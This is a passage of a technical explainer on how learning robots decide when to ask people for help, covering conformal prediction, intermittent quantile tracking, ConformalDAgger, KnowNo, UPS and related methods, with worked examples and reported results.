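4. For a new cup, the robot forms the set of all positions whose score is at most q, which here means every position within a distance q of its own prediction.

With 19 calibration cups and α = 0.1, k = 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th smallest error is 3 cm, the robot draws a circle with a radius of 3 cm around its predicted position, and the owner's preferred position will lie inside it with a probability of at least 90%.

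The proof uses only the ranking of the scores. If the new cup's error and the 19 old ones all come from the same conditions, the new error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 20, so it is among the 18 smallest with probability 18/20. Coverage is how often the set contains the right answer. A poor policy gets the same coverage as a good one but needs a larger circle. With fewer than nine calibration cups, k would be larger than n, and the robot could guarantee 90% coverage only by including every possible position.

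The 90% guarantee is an average over all cups, so if one cup in twenty is porcelain, the robot could be wrong about every porcelain cup and still meet the guarantee.

The proof also requires exchangeability, which means that the data would be just as likely in any other order. Cups drawn at random from one kitchen satisfy this condition, but successive moments of one movement do not, because each action affects what the robot sees next. Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026), in *ENCP*, studied this problem with simulated agents that follow written directions through buildings. In most of their tests, when they pooled single steps as calibration data, the sets missed the correct action more often than the guarantee allowed.

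Coverage of single steps is also a poor measure of coverage over a whole route. If each of ten steps had 90% coverage and the misses were independent, the agent's set would contain the correct action at every step on only 35% of routes. Feliren and colleagues therefore gave each calibration route one score, taken from its worst step. Complete routes can be exchangeable even though their steps are not. Across 300 random splits of the data, the average share of fully covered routes was within 0.2 percentage points of the target. That share fell when the test buildings had not been used for calibration, because the routes were then no longer exchangeable.

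Learning also breaks exchangeability. Firouzkouhi and colleagues used conformal prediction to decide, after each attempt at a task, which situations a robot should ask about. They scored each situation by its distance to the fifth-nearest situation the expert had already labelled, and set the threshold from situations the robot reached with its first policy, learned only from the expert's demonstrations. On a simulated double pendulum, they chose a setting at which the robot would nominally ask about 93% of situations, but it asked about roughly 3% because the policy improved and the set of labelled situations grew.

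The expert gave 66% fewer labels than with the method that needed the next fewest. The reduction was 48% on a pushing task, but on a one-legged hopping robot the method used a third more labels than its best competitor. Firouzkouhi and colleagues acknowledge that exchangeability does not hold here, and they use the nominal rate only to adjust how many questions the robot asks.

Conformal sets can also contain separate options instead of a range of positions. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) uses them to find out which of a robot's candidate actions a vision-language model cannot rule out.

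### Updating the interval from occasional corrections

A robot that learns from its owner cannot rely on one fixed set of calibration data, because she may change her mind. Quantile tracking adjusts q after every step instead:

q(t+1) = q(t) + γ(err − α)

Here err is 1 if the right answer fell outside the robot's set (a miss) and 0 if it fell inside (a hit). The size of the adjustment is set by γ. With α = 0.1, a miss raises q by 0.9γ and a hit lowers it by 0.1γ, so q stays level on average when there is one miss for every nine hits.

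This needs no exchangeability. If γ is constant, adding up the updates over T steps gives

q(T+1) − q(1) = γ × (number of misses − αT)

The left side is bounded because q can only fall when it is above the largest possible error B, where the robot cannot miss, and can only rise when it is below zero, where the robot always misses. Dividing both sides by γT then shows that the miss rate must approach α over time, whatever happens in the kitchen.

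Quantile tracking needs the right answer at every step, which would mean the owner never gets to put the joystick down. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, removed this requirement with Intermittent Quantile Tracking (IQT):

q(t+1) = q(t) + (γ/p)(err − α)obs

- q(t) is the current threshold, which determines the width of the interval.
- γ is the basic size of an adjustment.
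- p is the probability that the robot gets a label at this step, meaning that it sees the action the person would have taken.
- err is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit.
- α is the miss rate the robot aims for.
- obs is 1 if the label arrived and 0 if it did not.

Suppose α = 0.1, γ = 0.01, p = 0.2 and q = 0.04, or 4 cm if the robot measures positions in metres. If the owner gives a label and it is a miss, q rises to 0.04 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.085. If it is a hit, q falls to 0.04 − 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.035. If she gives no label, q stays at 0.04. Dividing γ by p makes each label count five times as much, to compensate for the four steps in five that have no label.

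Zhao and colleagues first tested IQT on standard forecasting data. In the results below, a simple model predicted Amazon's share price. The program received the true price only 10% of the time, and the target was 90% coverage. The step setting is a multiple of the largest recent error.

| Step setting | Coverage without dividing by p | Average width | Coverage when dividing by p | Average width |
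|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.3% | 47 | 93.7% | 425 |
| 0.1 | 87.6% | 17 | 90.3% | 47 |
| 0.01 | 69.0% | 9 | 87.6% | 17 |

Below the first row, each result in the right column matches the result one row higher in the left column. When p is always 0.1, dividing by it is the same as taking steps ten times as large. The correction can do more than that only when p varies, as it does if the robot asks for labels more often at some times than at others. The table also shows that, with large steps, a single miss can make the interval too wide to be useful.

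For a constant γ, the bound on the gap between the actual miss rate and α is

(B + γ/p) / (γT)

With the numbers above and a largest possible error of 10 cm, the gap after T steps is at most 15/T. After 100 steps it could still be 15 percentage points, and it takes 1,500 steps to guarantee a gap of at most one point.

This bound cannot hold in every run, although Zhao and colleagues do not state it as an average. If no labels arrive, q never changes, so a bad starting value stays bad. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) describes the guarantee for this kind of update as holding in expectation, meaning on average over the possible patterns of labels.

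The proof also assumes that the robot is equally likely to receive a label whether or not it was wrong. Owners break this assumption by stepping in when they see a mistake. Suppose an owner responds to 80% of misses and confirms only 10% of hits. With α = 0.1, q would then settle where the true miss rate is about 1.4%. The robot would miss less often than its 10% target, but its intervals would be wider than necessary and it would ask too many questions.

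### ConformalDAgger

Zhao and colleagues built IQT into ConformalDAgger, which works as follows:

1. The robot trains a first policy on demonstrations.
2. At each step, the policy predicts an action, and IQT puts an interval around it. Each direction of movement has its own upper and lower threshold.
3. If the interval is wider than a limit τ, the robot asks the person to take over. She can also step in without being asked.
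4. Whenever she acts, IQT compares her action with the interval and updates the thresholds.
5. After a round of use, which Zhao and colleagues call a deployment episode, the robot adds her actions to its data and retrains the policy.

Zhao and colleagues first tested their method in a simulation in which a robot carries a cup to a goal. The policy started from 10 demonstrations and then went through 15 deployment episodes. A program played the expert, answering the robot's requests and also stepping in at random on 20% of steps. They used five random seeds and compared the method with EnsembleDAgger, SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger. EnsembleDAgger used three copies of the policy, while SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger rely on a classifier that predicts when the robot's action will differ from the expert's.

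In the main test, the expert's goal moved at episode 5. With ConformalDAgger, the share of steps under the expert's control immediately rose from about 20% to about 60%, while with EnsembleDAgger it stayed near 30%. ConformalDAgger's miss rate, which is how often its interval failed to contain the expert's action, peaked at 0.4 and settled at 0.2. EnsembleDAgger's interval was three standard deviations of the copies' actions. Its miss rate reached 1.0 because the copies had agreed on the old goal, and then settled at 0.4.

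ConformalDAgger did not have this advantage in every situation:

| What changed after training | ConformalDAgger compared with EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|
| The goal moved all at once | Asked much more, missed less and learned the new goal faster |
| The goal moved in three smaller stages | Asked about as often at the first and last stages and more at the second; missed less throughout |
| The robot's starting position moved | About the same |
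| Nothing | About the same |

The third row makes sense because a new starting position puts the robot in unfamiliar places, which disagreement between copies can detect. ConformalDAgger's strength is specific to changes in what the person wants.

More frequent labels did not always help. When the expert stepped in on 50% or 90% of steps and kept the same goal, ConformalDAgger's intervals contained the expert's action so many times in a row that they became too narrow, and they then missed it more often than they were supposed to. At 90%, all the methods learned a new goal quickly, so a better measure of uncertainty could add little.

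Zhao and colleagues then taught a real arm with seven joints to wipe a marker line off a whiteboard. A person steered the arm with a virtual-reality controller to demonstrate wiping in a straight line 50 times. The robot learned a diffusion policy from these demonstrations and did the task 25 times before retraining. In one condition, the person kept wiping in a straight line, and in the other, she switched to a zigzag. The computer randomly prompted her to step in 20% of the time. To ask for help, the robot stopped and showed an alert on a screen.

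With the straight line, the robot's uncertainty stayed below the limit in the run that Zhao and colleagues illustrate. With the zigzag, it rose past the limit about halfway through, and the robot's requests led to up to about 35 time steps of human control. EnsembleDAgger and SafeDAgger requested only slightly more help than before. LazyDAgger requested help in a similar pattern to ConformalDAgger, but not in every run, so it collected less data on the new movement. After retraining, ConformalDAgger's policy produced the clearest zigzag, though this was judged by eye.

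The comparison with EnsembleDAgger is weaker here than in the simulation because Zhao and colleagues drew three samples from one diffusion policy instead of training several copies. Such samples mostly reflect the variety in the demonstrations, which were nearly identical once the sponge touched the board. Repeated sampling did not detect the change, but a true ensemble might have done somewhat better.

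ConformalDAgger also collected about twice as many labels as EnsembleDAgger when the goal moved, and a policy with more labels should learn the new goal faster. The simulation provides some evidence that timing mattered too, because LazyDAgger needed even more of the expert's time. In another simulated task, threading a ring onto a peg, ConformalDAgger again asked for more help and ended with the highest success rate when working without it. Giving every method the same number of labels would separate the effect of timing from the effect of having more labels.

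### Short tasks and unanswered questions

The guarantee behind ConformalDAgger applies to the long run, but robot tasks are short. Tasks in the cup simulation lasted at most 100 steps, and the method resets its thresholds at the start of each deployment episode, so steps from earlier episodes don't count towards the long run. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and rely on their experiments to show that the intervals are still useful.

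A robot's intervals can also have the right coverage without being useful. The robot could reach 90% coverage by including every possible action nine times out of ten and none the tenth time, but these intervals wouldn't help it decide when to ask for help.

No theorem determines τ, the width at which the robot asks for help. Zhao and colleagues tuned it by hand so that the robot would ask a few questions before anything had changed. At τ = 0.03, both ConformalDAgger and EnsembleDAgger asked for help on 70–80% of steps in the first episode. At 0.09, EnsembleDAgger no longer detected the new goal. ConformalDAgger worked with values from 0.03 to 0.15, but at 0.18 and above it could fail to ask and relied on the person to step in. An engineer would need to tune τ for each robot and task without knowing what the owner will change her mind about.

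The method also assumes that the person always answers. If she is on the phone and ignores half the requests, the formula uses p = 1 when it should use 0.5, and it gives each of her answers half the weight it should.

Another, less obvious limitation is that the interval's width depends only on the thresholds, which change with feedback, and not on what the robot currently sees. After fifty mugs that all went well, the robot would put the same narrow interval around its action for the porcelain cup as for the next mug. Zhao and colleagues also describe a version for policies that predict an upper and lower limit for each situation, so the width can vary from cup to cup. Zhao's earlier work on assistive teleoperation uses such limits, but with constant feedback. Another remedy would be to combine IQT, which responds to changes in the owner's wishes, with a measure of familiarity, which responds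 to new kinds of cup.

Wang and colleagues later added prior knowledge about how large the errors are likely to be, so the thresholds do not have to start from nothing. They tested this by using radio signals to locate devices inside three buildings. The program found out the true position 50%, 30% or 10% of the time, depending on the building. The miss rate approached the target of 10%, whereas an earlier method that used prior knowledge ended above it. A manufacturer might supply such knowledge from other kitchens, although nobody has tried this with a robot.

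In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026) consider a person who responds only when asked. In each round, the program either gives a prediction set or asks the person for the right answer, and it never finds out whether the sets it gave were correct. This resembles the situation of a robot that works while its owner is out and can call her now and then.

Their method asks at random and uses each answer to work out how every possible threshold would have performed. Over T rounds, it asks in a fraction T^(−1/3) of them, which is 10% of 1,000 rounds and 1% of a million. Its expected coverage falls short of the chosen level by an amount that shrinks at the same rate. Skalse and colleagues prove that a cleverer way of choosing when to ask cannot improve this guarantee in the worst case. Their proof assumes that the situations are fixed in advance, but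 a robot's actions influence what it encounters next.

None of these methods identifies the cause of the uncertainty. An interval may be 8 cm wide because the owner's instruction could refer to two places on the shelf, or because the policy has never learned to hold a thin rim. From the width alone, the robot cannot determine whether to ask her a question or hand her the joystick.

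## Telling an unclear instruction from a missing skill

A robot that responds to its uncertainty in the wrong way wastes its owner's time. If it asks "Which shelf?" when it doesn't know how to grip the mug, her answer doesn't help. If it hands her the joystick when the instruction is unclear, she spends a minute steering the mug to a place the robot could have reached by itself.

Splitting the uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts does not settle whether the robot needs more training data or should ask the user a question. Recordings from other kitchens would not reveal which shelf the user means today, but asking her would. The robot therefore has to compare her instruction with what it is able to do. The first methods of this kind used only the instruction.

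### Robots that choose among written plans

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) studied robots that plan with a large language model, a network trained on text to predict what comes next. In one example, a person tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when several bowls are on the counter, one of them metal.

A language model can give a probability to any written plan, but it multiplies the probabilities of the words, so long plans score badly whatever their merit. If every word had a probability of 0.8, a five-word plan would score 0.33 and a ten-word plan 0.11. The method of Ren and colleagues, KnowNo, avoids this by turning planning into a multiple-choice question:

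1. The language model reads a description of the scene and the instruction, and writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D.
2. The program adds option E, "an option not listed here".
3. The language model answers with one letter, and the probabilities of the five letters become the scores.
4. Conformal prediction keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold, which comes from 400 scenarios with known answers.
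5. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the person to choose.

In tests on a mobile robot in an office kitchen, KnowNo was set to produce correct plans in 85% of trials. The plan was right in 87%, and the robot asked for help in 67%. Without help, 62% of its plans were right. With a simpler rule, which added options until their scores reached a fixed total, the robot also planned correctly in 87% of trials but asked for help in 81%.

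The quality of the scores mainly affected how often the robot asked for help. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which favoured the letters D and E over A and B, 87% of the plans were still right, but the help rate rose to 86%.

The robot completed the task in only 76% of trials, so in about one trial in nine it had the right plan but failed to carry it out. Ren and colleagues list among the main limitations of their work that the guarantee assumes the robot can do whatever the plan requires. Option E does not cover these failures, because it stands for a plan the language model has not generated rather than a movement the arm cannot make.

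KnowNo also asked many unnecessary questions. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) tried to reduce these by letting the planner look up earlier reasoning. For each of 400 example tasks, people marked the right options and a language model wrote an explanation of why they were right. When a new instruction arrives, the planner finds the three example tasks with the most similar wording and shows their explanations to the language model before it judges its own options.

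Many of the test tasks involved safety. A request to heat food in "a bowl" seems ambiguous if there is a metal bowl and a plastic one, but becomes clear once the planner rules out the metal one. With two microwave-safe bowls, the request stays ambiguous. The instruction "place a metal bowl in the microwave" is clear but unsafe. The table gives the results for 200 tasks with GPT-4 Turbo as the planner. The two conformal methods aimed for 85% success. In the method in the last column, the language model just listed the options it considered right.

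| | KnowNo | Introspective planning, conformal | Introspective planning, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right option among those kept | 84.5% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| Tasks on which the robot asked | 77.5% | 63.0% | 67.5% |
| Clear tasks on which it asked anyway | 51.3% | 6.4% | 0% |
| Wrong when it did not ask | 35.3% | 21.6% | 3.8% |

KnowNo asked the most questions and was still wrong most often when it did not ask, so its questions often came at the wrong moments. Its help rate alone would not have shown this. The direct version did best on the other three measures, but it has no guarantee.

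The stored explanations help the planner separate ambiguous requests from unsafe ones, but Liang and colleagues caution that their method cannot distinguish between types of uncertainty. The robot asks a question whenever several options remain, whatever the reason for its uncertainty.

Another way to reduce the number of questions is to change the language model itself. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, noted that ordinary training takes no account of the sets that conformal prediction will later build. They added a penalty for sets that contain more than the right action:

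L = L_CE + λ × average of ψ · max(p_rival − δ, 0)

- L_CE is the usual training loss, which rewards a high probability for the right action.
- p_rival is the highest probability of any wrong action.
- δ is the probability an action needs to enter the set. The program recalculates it at intervals during training.
- ψ is close to 1 when the right action is in the set and close to 0 when it is not.
- λ sets the weight of the penalty. The main experiment used 0.1.

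With δ = 0.3, the penalty is about 0.05 when the right action scores 0.60 and a rival action scores 0.35. If the rival drops to 0.25, it leaves the set and the penalty disappears. If the right action scores only 0.10, ψ removes most of the penalty, so the model learns to choose the right action before it learns to ask for help less often.

Wang and colleagues trained a small language model to plan in a simulated grid, where it could turn, move forward, pick things up, put them down and open doors. Adding CoFineLLM's penalty to the training cut the help rate, the share of steps on which the model asked for help, from 12.7% to 9.7%. It also raised the share of missions without a question from 41.2% to 49.8%. With or without the penalty, the model completed 98.7% of missions correctly. In a new grid with cars and fire hydrants, the penalty cut the help rate from 11.7% to 6.0%. When the researchers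 raised the certainty target to 96%, the benefit shrank, and the penalty cut the help rate only from 14.4% to 13.3%.

Missions such as "put the yellow ball next to the red key" leave little doubt about what the person wants, so a planner that settles on one action is better. If an instruction could refer to either of two shelves, the same penalty would discourage a question the robot should ask. CoFineLLM also assumes the robot's skills work.

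### Comparing the instruction with what the robot can do

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop that assumption. Their method, uncertainty-aware policy steering (UPS), builds the multiple-choice options from movements that the robot's own policy proposes. If none of these movements does what the person asked, the robot has evidence that it lacks the skill. UPS works like this:

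1. The policy proposes ten different movements for the current stage of the task, such as grasping a cup or placing it. Yuan and colleagues used a diffusion policy.
2. A world model, a network that predicts what the cameras will see after an action, predicts the outcome of each movement. The policy plans a short stretch, the world model predicts the view at the end of it, and the policy plans the next stretch from that predicted view, until the stage is complete.
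3. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, describes each predicted outcome in a sentence, such as "the robot places the cup in the left bin".
4. The program merges descriptions that mean the same and adds the option "none of the above".
5. A VLM gives each option a probability of being what the person wants.
6. Conformal prediction turns these probabilities into a set, and the set determines whether the robot acts, asks a question or requests an intervention.

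In step 5, a VLM tends to be too sure of itself. Suppose the owner says "put the mug away" and all ten movements end on the lower shelf. The VLM sees one sensible option and may give it 95%, without considering that she might have meant the upper shelf. Yuan and colleagues therefore have the VLM list her possible intentions first and then judge the options under each one:

P(option) = Σ P(option given the intention) × P(intention given the instruction), summed over the possible intentions

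Suppose the VLM gives the lower shelf a probability of 0.6 and the upper shelf 0.4. If she meant the lower shelf, the proposed movement is right with probability 0.95 and "none" with probability 0.05. If she meant the upper shelf, these numbers are reversed. The movement then scores 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59, and "none", the possibility that the policy has overlooked something she wants, now has a substantial score of 0.41.

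As with the robot's list of 16 possible preferences, the calculation only helps if the right intention is on the list.

### From scores to a response

To calibrate the set, Yuan and colleagues collected 80 examples per task, half with clear instructions and half with ambiguous ones. A person marked every acceptable option at each stage. The score for one example is

s = 1 − (the lowest probability that the VLM gave to any acceptable option at any stage)

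If the right grasp has a probability of 0.9 and two acceptable placements have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35, the UPS score is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. KnowNo uses the most probable acceptable option at each stage, which would give 1 − 0.55 = 0.45. KnowNo only needs the set to contain one acceptable option, whereas UPS aims to include all of them, so that the robot asks the owner which shelf she prefers instead of guessing. The drawback is that the robot asks an unnecessary question when she has no preference.

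With 80 examples and an error budget of 15%, the threshold is the 69th smallest score, because 81 × 0.85 = 68.85, which rounds up to 69. If that score is 0.7, the set includes every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. The table applies this threshold to four invented kitchen cases.

| Instruction | Outcomes of the ten movements | Probabilities | Set | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
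| "Put the mug on the lower shelf" | Some lower shelf, some upper | Lower 0.90, upper 0.04, none 0.06 | Lower | Put it on the lower shelf |
| "Put the mug away" | Some lower shelf, some upper | Lower 0.48, upper 0.46, none 0.06 | Lower, upper | Ask which shelf |
| "Stand the porcelain cup by itself" | All on top of another cup | Stacked 0.07, none 0.93 | None | Request an intervention |
| "Put the mug away" | All lower shelf | Lower 0.59, none 0.41 | Lower, none | Ask |

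The last case is awkward because the set contains both an action and "none". UPS treats every set with more than one option as an unclear instruction, so the robot asks, which works in this example. If the owner answers "the lower shelf", the VLM re-evaluates the options and the robot goes ahead. If she answers "the upper shelf", only "none" remains, and the robot requests an intervention.

The same set can also arise when the instruction is clear but it is unclear whether the outcome satisfies it. Suppose the owner asked for the lower shelf, and in every predicted outcome the mug stands there with its base partly over the edge. The VLM might give this option 0.55 and "none" 0.45, because it is unclear whether that placement counts as success. The robot would ask what she wants, she would repeat "the lower shelf", and the set would stay the same. UPS would then ask again, because it keeps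 asking until one option remains. It would be better to ask whether she would accept a mug in that position, but the rule for choosing a response does not distinguish an unclear instruction from an unclear outcome.

The mix of calibration examples also affects the threshold. When two options are both acceptable, their probabilities cannot both be above 0.5, so an ambiguous example scores at least 0.5. In the experiments, nearly all ambiguous examples scored between 0.5 and 0.7, while most clear examples scored lower. Since half the examples were ambiguous, they largely determined the threshold.

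Suppose instead that an engineer calibrated the robot in a household where only four of the 80 instructions were ambiguous, and the 69th smallest score was 0.2. An option would then need a probability of at least 0.8 to enter the set. Two options cannot both reach that, so the robot would never ask a question. It would still meet its 85% target on average, because its mistakes on the ambiguous instructions would fall within the 15% of errors that the target allows. If the robot split its probability evenly between "lower" and "upper", the set would be empty, and none of the three responses covers that case.

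### What the robot gained by asking

Yuan and colleagues tested UPS on two tasks with a real arm. In one, the arm put a cup into a bin marked "clean" or one marked "dirty". In the other, it inserted a table leg into the left or right hole of a tabletop. In a third task, a simulated arm placed a nut on a peg with the handle facing left or right. The table shows how often the real arm put the cup where the person wanted it, with 20 trials for each kind of instruction.

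| | Clear instruction | Ambiguous instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 35% | 35% |
| VLM chooses a movement, without calibration | 80% | 50% |
| UPS with questions | 85% | 65% |
| UPS with questions, after learning from interventions | 90% | 80% |

For clear instructions, most of the improvement came from letting a VLM choose among the movements, and calibration added one success in 20. For ambiguous instructions, calibration and questions added three successes.

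They also compared how much work each method gave the person. In HG-DAgger, she watches and decides when to take over, while EnsembleDAgger hands her control based on disagreement between copies of the policy. The intervention rate is the average share of a trial's steps in which she controls the robot.

| Task | UPS | HG-DAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup into a bin | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
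| Block insertion | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Nut on a peg (simulated) | 0.058 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

EnsembleDAgger's high rates probably come from false alarms that arise when several movements would work. UPS avoids these because it treats two different grasps with the same result as one option.

The small difference between UPS and HG-DAgger on block insertion is less certain, because a question without an intervention counts as only one step. If each trial lasted 300 steps and half the trials included one question, counting each question as ten steps would add 9 × 0.5 / 300 = 0.015 to UPS's rate and put it above HG-DAgger's. But HG-DAgger's rate leaves out the time the person spends watching. The intervention rate only roughly measures how much effort different requests take from a person.

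### Learning from the interventions

When only "none" remains in the set, the robot picks one of its movements at random, starts to carry it out and asks the person to correct it. She steers with a hand controller. Meanwhile, the policy keeps calculating what it would have done, and the robot records the difference:

Δa = a_human − a_policy

If the policy would have moved the gripper 2 cm to the left and a human operator moves it 5 cm to the left, the difference is 3 cm. A second, smaller network, the residual policy, learns to predict these differences from the camera images and the original action, while the original policy stays unchanged. A classifier learns when a correction is needed, using the periods when the operator was in control as positive examples.

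The next time the robot works alone, it again proposes ten movements, five from the original policy and five that include the learned correction wherever the classifier calls for it. If the correction is wrong for a particular mug, the VLM can still choose one of the original movements, so the robot keeps its old skills.

After this training, the old threshold's guarantee no longer holds, because the new cases differ from the calibration examples. Before the intervention, every proposed movement may have put the porcelain cup on a stack, making "none" the right answer. Afterwards, some movements may leave the cup standing by itself, and the right answer is one of those. The VLM now chooses from different options, so its errors may also differ. Yuan and colleagues therefore recalibrate after retraining, which requires someone to mark the acceptable options in new examples, in addition to the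 work of giving the demonstration.

In the cup task with ambiguous instructions, UPS at first succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, correctly asked for physical help in five and did the wrong thing in two. After learning, it succeeded in 16, did the wrong thing in four and never asked for physical help. The numbers are small, but a robot that has just learned a skill may be worse at noticing when the skill falls short.

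After learning from the same number of interventions, HG-DAgger succeeded in 11 of the 20 ambiguous cup trials and EnsembleDAgger in 10. Yuan and colleagues conclude that UPS collects more useful data. Their comparison does not separate the effect of the data from other differences, because the robots trained with the other two methods had no VLM to choose among movements and could not ask which bin the person meant. UPS had already succeeded in 13 trials before it learned from any interventions.

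### When the description is wrong

The main weakness of UPS is that its guarantee assumes the world model predicts outcomes correctly and the VLM describes them correctly and completely. Yuan and colleagues state both assumptions and leave the uncertainty in these steps to future work.

Suppose the world model predicts that the porcelain cup will stand on the shelf when in fact it will tip over. The VLM is given the description "the cup stands by itself on the lower shelf" and scores this option 0.95, and the robot drops the cup. The conformal calculation still worked by its own standard, because it selected the right description from the list. The person who prepared the calibration data also judged descriptions of predicted outcomes, so such errors do not count towards the 15% error allowance. If the descriptions were wrong in a further 10% of cases, the guarantee would fall from 85% to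 75%.

A true description can also leave out what matters. "The cup is on the lower shelf" omits that the cup's thin rim touches a heavy mug. In the cup task, Yuan and colleagues gave the VLM detailed instructions and example images. For example, they instructed it to judge whether a grasp had succeeded by checking whether the wrist camera showed the whole rim of the cup or only part of it. A household robot would need descriptions that work for objects nobody prepared it for.

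Success rates on block insertion and the simulated nut stayed slightly below the 85% target, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to the world model's difficulty with precise contact. UPS replaces KnowNo's assumption that the robot can carry out any plan with the assumption that it can predict the result. Engineers can check this by comparing predicted and actual outcomes.

The VLM's probabilities are another source of error, although calibration partly makes up for it. UPS prompts the VLM to write out its probabilities, which Yuan and colleagues found worked better than using the probabilities the network assigns to the answer letters. Written probabilities may become less useful over a long task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested software agents, not robots, on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat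 a baseline that used only the current step number.

### Looking for trouble inside the policy

The internal activity of a vision-language-action policy may show a problem before it is visible. *SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026) adds two checks to such a policy without retraining it.

The first check compares the policy's internal state with states recorded while a task was going well. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which for a single number is

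d = |z − μ| / σ

where z is the current value, μ is the average value in the recordings and σ is their standard deviation. With an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 has a distance of 3. For the thousands of numbers in a real network, the full formula also accounts for how they vary together. If the distance exceeds a limit, the robot can pause.

If the state looks normal, the policy proposes several movements. A second network estimates how far each could be from what an expert would do, and the robot chooses the movement with the lowest estimate. Conformal prediction then adds the same correction to every estimate. The corrected estimate is a valid upper limit under the calibration conditions, but the correction cannot change which movement the robot picks.

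The two checks detect different problems. An arm that has knocked over the drying rack is in an abnormal state whatever it does next, while an arm in a normal state may still propose one clumsy movement among several good ones. Neither check is designed to detect an unclear instruction. When the owner says "put the mug away" in a familiar kitchen, the internal state may look normal, and placing the mug on either shelf may be close to something an expert once did. Lyu and colleagues also note that their estimate relies on the expert's action being a good reference. An unusual grasp that works well can therefore score badly.

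A robot can resolve some doubts without asking a person. *SCALE* (2026) describes a policy that considers a wider range of actions when it is more uncertain. In one example, a robot that always took its most likely action ran into a bowl. With SCALE, the robot became more uncertain while carrying an object, so it considered more alternatives and found a higher path over the bowl. This is better for the owner than being asked a question, provided that the robot is unsure how to move and not what she wants.

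Other work, including *INSIGHT* (2025), uses signals from inside the policy to decide when to call for help. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests a robot that looks up stored demonstrations as it works and asks for help when they do not give it enough guidance. A network trained to predict action uncertainty gave a better balance between task success and the number of questions asked than two simpler signals: the visual distance between the current scene and the stored demonstrations, and the entropy of the policy's actions, a measure of how widely they are spread.

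### A robot that stops when it reaches its limits

In November 2026, a group in Munich led by Ralf Römer and Angela Schoellig announced a robot that judges whether it can do a task, and stops and waits if it is not sure (Technische Universität München, *“Self-reflective” robot recognizes its limitations*, 2026). A person then works through the unfamiliar movement with the robot, and the group retrains its policy on the situations where it was uncertain. Römer reports that this reduces the amount of training by up to 20%.

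The robot stores each new movement in an adapter, a small set of extra weights beside the original network, as in *CLARE* (Römer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). For each task, it also trains a small network to reconstruct the policy's internal signals. This network makes smaller errors on signals like those from its own task than on others. When the robot is working, it uses the adapter whose network makes the smallest error, so nobody has to tell it which task it is doing.

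The program also uses these errors to decide when a new task needs a new adapter. Suppose the network for mugs has an average error of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the demonstrations with porcelain cups give an average error of 0.16. The new task is then (0.16 − 0.10) / 0.02 = 3 standard deviations away from mugs. If the new task is beyond a chosen limit for every known task, the program adds an adapter to that part of the policy. In the experiments, each new task added about 2% to the size of the policy. Like the residual policy in UPS, an adapter leaves the original weights unchanged, which protects the skills the robot already has.

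CLARE always selects the best-matching adapter, even if every match is poor, so the robot needs a separate threshold for when to stop. Stopping is also a cruder response than those in UPS. A robot that halts in front of the cupboard may be unable to hold the porcelain cup, or it may only need to know which shelf to use, and the owner has to work out which before she can help.

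## Deciding when to ask for help

Even when a robot knows what kind of help it needs, it has to decide whether the help is worth an interruption. The basic rule compares two costs. If the robot carries on alone, it fails with probability p, and a failure costs C. If it asks, it uses up c worth of the person's time and attention, and her help reliably fixes the problem. The robot should ask when

p × C > c, or p > c / C

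Suppose a robot assigns a penalty of 100 to breaking a porcelain cup and 20 to calling its owner over from the next room. It should ask for help whenever the chance of breaking the cup is above 0.2. If the owner is in a meeting and the penalty for interrupting her is 80, the robot should ask only when that chance is above 0.8.

Help can also fail. If r is the chance that the cup breaks even though the robot asked, asking is worthwhile only when

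(p − r) × C > c

The table shows how the threshold for p changes with the helper.

| Helper | Help costs 20 | Help costs 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate and always right | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Wrong one time in ten | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Wrong three times in ten | 0.5 | Never ask |
| Takes 30 seconds, and each second of waiting costs 1 | 0.5 | Never ask |
| Arrives too late to prevent half of the failures | 0.4 | Never ask |

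The last two rows show two effects of a slow helper. If the robot can hold the cup still, waiting only adds to the cost. If the cup is already slipping, r increases too, because some cups will break before she reaches the joystick.

*Shared Control with Black Box Agents using Oracle Queries* (2024) found that consulting an expert at every step could hurt performance in a strategy task. In a simulated moon landing, simple rules for choosing when to consult the expert cut queries from 200 to about 18, with nearly the same results.

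The rule is hard to apply because the robot does not know p. Practical methods therefore compare a substitute for p with a threshold. Disagreement between copies of the robot's policy, for example, shows that the robot is unsure which action to take, but the actions they choose may all be safe. The rule also does not account for what the robot learns from an answer. If one answer about the porcelain cup prevents mistakes for years, the robot should ask at a lower p.

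### Missed failures and needless requests in surgery

Thompson, Koe and colleagues (2025), in *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, put a price on needless requests. Their surgical robot pulled pieces of chicken and beef into a target shape, and a person took over by teleoperation when it asked. They wanted to minimise

missed failures + w × needless requests

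where w is the chance that a needless request causes a failure elsewhere, for example because it distracts a surgeon from another patient.

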